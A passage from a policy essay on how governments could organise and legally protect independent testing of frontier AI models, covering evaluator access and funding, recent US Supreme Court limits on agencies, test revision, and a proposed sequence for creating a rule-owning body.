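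**Legitimacy.** Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to distrust an industry-funded American body, so they would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups. They also want the body to examine privacy and other rights, because the public may not trust one that studies only what companies and security agencies fear. Hassabis expects other countries to accept American rules to keep access to American technology and customers. He may be right about developers that want to sell in the United States, but a foreign regulator still needs to know how the testers worked before deciding whether to rely on an American test.

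Altman has proposed a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The forum would certify countries as well as companies, so it would need diplomatic agreement before it could do much.

**Access and talent.** The proposal would cover both funding and access to models, including those in internal use, in one multiyear agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would still bind only the companies that sign it. To train more evaluators, the proposal would pay for students' education in return for public service. Companies would also lend engineers to build the shared tools, but those engineers would not judge the models.

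Benchmarks become too easy, testers often omit the uncertainty in their results, and a model may change soon after its test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and to call early evaluations provisional. Such certification is sensible for annual assurance, but it cannot settle whether a particular model may be released, because a developer with excellent procedures can still build a model that is too dangerous to release. Somebody will have to make that decision on imperfect evidence.

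### The Supreme Court's limits on agencies

American agencies have less legal protection than they did a few years ago. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the change through several Supreme Court decisions.

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide the meaning themselves. Suppose Congress lets an agency block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", and the agency blocks one that helps a novice with most of the steps in making a pathogen. The developer could ask a judge to read the phrase more narrowly. Congress could make a narrower reading less likely by defining the risks in detail or by stating expressly that the agency sets the thresholds.

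In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of some expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A fixed term would therefore give little protection to the head of an American regulator who blocked a favoured company's model, though it could shield the director of a British institute from a minister.

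Another decision, *Jarkesy*, stops agencies from imposing some civil penalties through their own judges. A regulator that wants to fine a developer will probably have to make its case to a jury in federal court.

A private body can still promise its members more security. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) recommends irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons for each decision. Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. But Meta's business rarely depends on one post, and an AI developer would have far more to lose from a ruling against its flagship model.

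If Congress gave a private body the power to block models, courts might treat its members as government officers whom the president must be able to remove, much as the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB in 2010. In the United States it would therefore be safer to separate evaluating a model from deciding whether to block it. Evaluators with protected funding could publish a conclusion that no official may edit. An official whom the president can dismiss would then make the decision, and would have to explain any departure from the evaluators' conclusion. The president could still get the decision he wanted, but could not easily hide that it went against the evidence.

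### Tests that go out of date

Caputo also gives an example of how slowly a federal rule can change. Revising one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation. An AI agency would need to revise its tests far more often.

A legal rule often uses something easy to measure as a proxy for what legislators care about, and the two can diverge. A paper summarised in LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this problem misspecification and discusses computing thresholds as an example.

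A fixed test protocol can fail in the same way. Questions about laboratory methods may measure the danger well while models only answer questions. They measure much less of it once an agent can search the literature, order materials and correct its own mistakes, and the score may stay the same while the danger grows.

Legislators could give each kind of rule its own timetable. The statute could last for years. For example, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal scheme that would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The regulator could review each year which developers and risks the law covers, as Anthropic suggests. Evaluators could replace individual tests at any time, provided they published their reasons.

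### Setting up a rule owner

A new rule owner depends on some decisions being in place before others. A sensible order would be:

1. **Legal designation.** The law names the rule owner and assigns each of the eight tasks. It also says who decides when that body and a sector regulator disagree.
2. **Objective.** The owner's main duty is to prevent severe harm from frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. Promoting the national AI industry belongs to another office.
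3. **Access power.** Developers must provide models, records and staff by a set date. The law also says whether a release waits if the test runs late. Access comes before funding because a rich evaluator can still learn only what it is allowed to see.
4. **Funding.** Public money pays for writing the standards. A compulsory levy on developers pays for the tests and the shared tools, through a fund that no developer controls.
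5. **Tester admission.** The owner licenses testers for particular kinds of work and assigns them to developers. It rechecks some of their results and occasionally gives them a model with planted faults.
6. **Secure handling of results.** Before the first test, the owner decides what the public, the developer and officials with security clearances will each receive.
7. **Publication duty.** Every public report states what the testers examined, for how long, what the developer refused and what they concluded. Someone other than the developer approves the redactions.
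8. **Revision cycle.** Each test has an expiry date, and a serious incident triggers an early review.
9. **Foreign recognition.** The owner issues an attestation, as European financial authorities do, and lets foreign counterparts observe the test. This comes last because another government cannot judge a procedure that does not exist yet.

### What can start without a new law

Much of the second half of this list needs no legislation. CAISSI could publish qualifications for testers and a minimum level of access, and developers could write both into their contracts. Companies that signed the White House Accord must hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, so even a short document from CAISSI would be useful now. The same contracts could include expiry dates for tests, rules for secret findings and a right to publish. Developers could also start a voluntary fund for evaluators.

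The president can designate a coordinating body and set its objective by executive order, but a successor can undo the order. A publication policy is equally fragile, as CAISI's silence since the summer has shown. The government can pressure developers through procurement and export controls, but neither gives evaluators a general right of access. Only Congress can create that right, a compulsory levy or a lasting power to block releases.

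In Britain, ministers could give AISI the job of writing common rules now, but they need Parliament to pass a law before they can compel access. The EU has already passed the laws for designation and access. Without amending the AI Act, the European Commission could publish its own test procedure and the minimum time it allows for an evaluation.

Recognition of foreign tests can begin informally. AISI and CAISSI have already tested a model together, and they could agree on a common record of the version they tested, the access they had and the methods they used. Formal recognition would have little effect in the United States until a federal law required a test that a foreign test could replace.

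Congress may take a while to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Some Republicans are sympathetic, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

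Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if the bill became law as early as January 2027, evaluators would have to rely largely on voluntary arrangements until July 2028.
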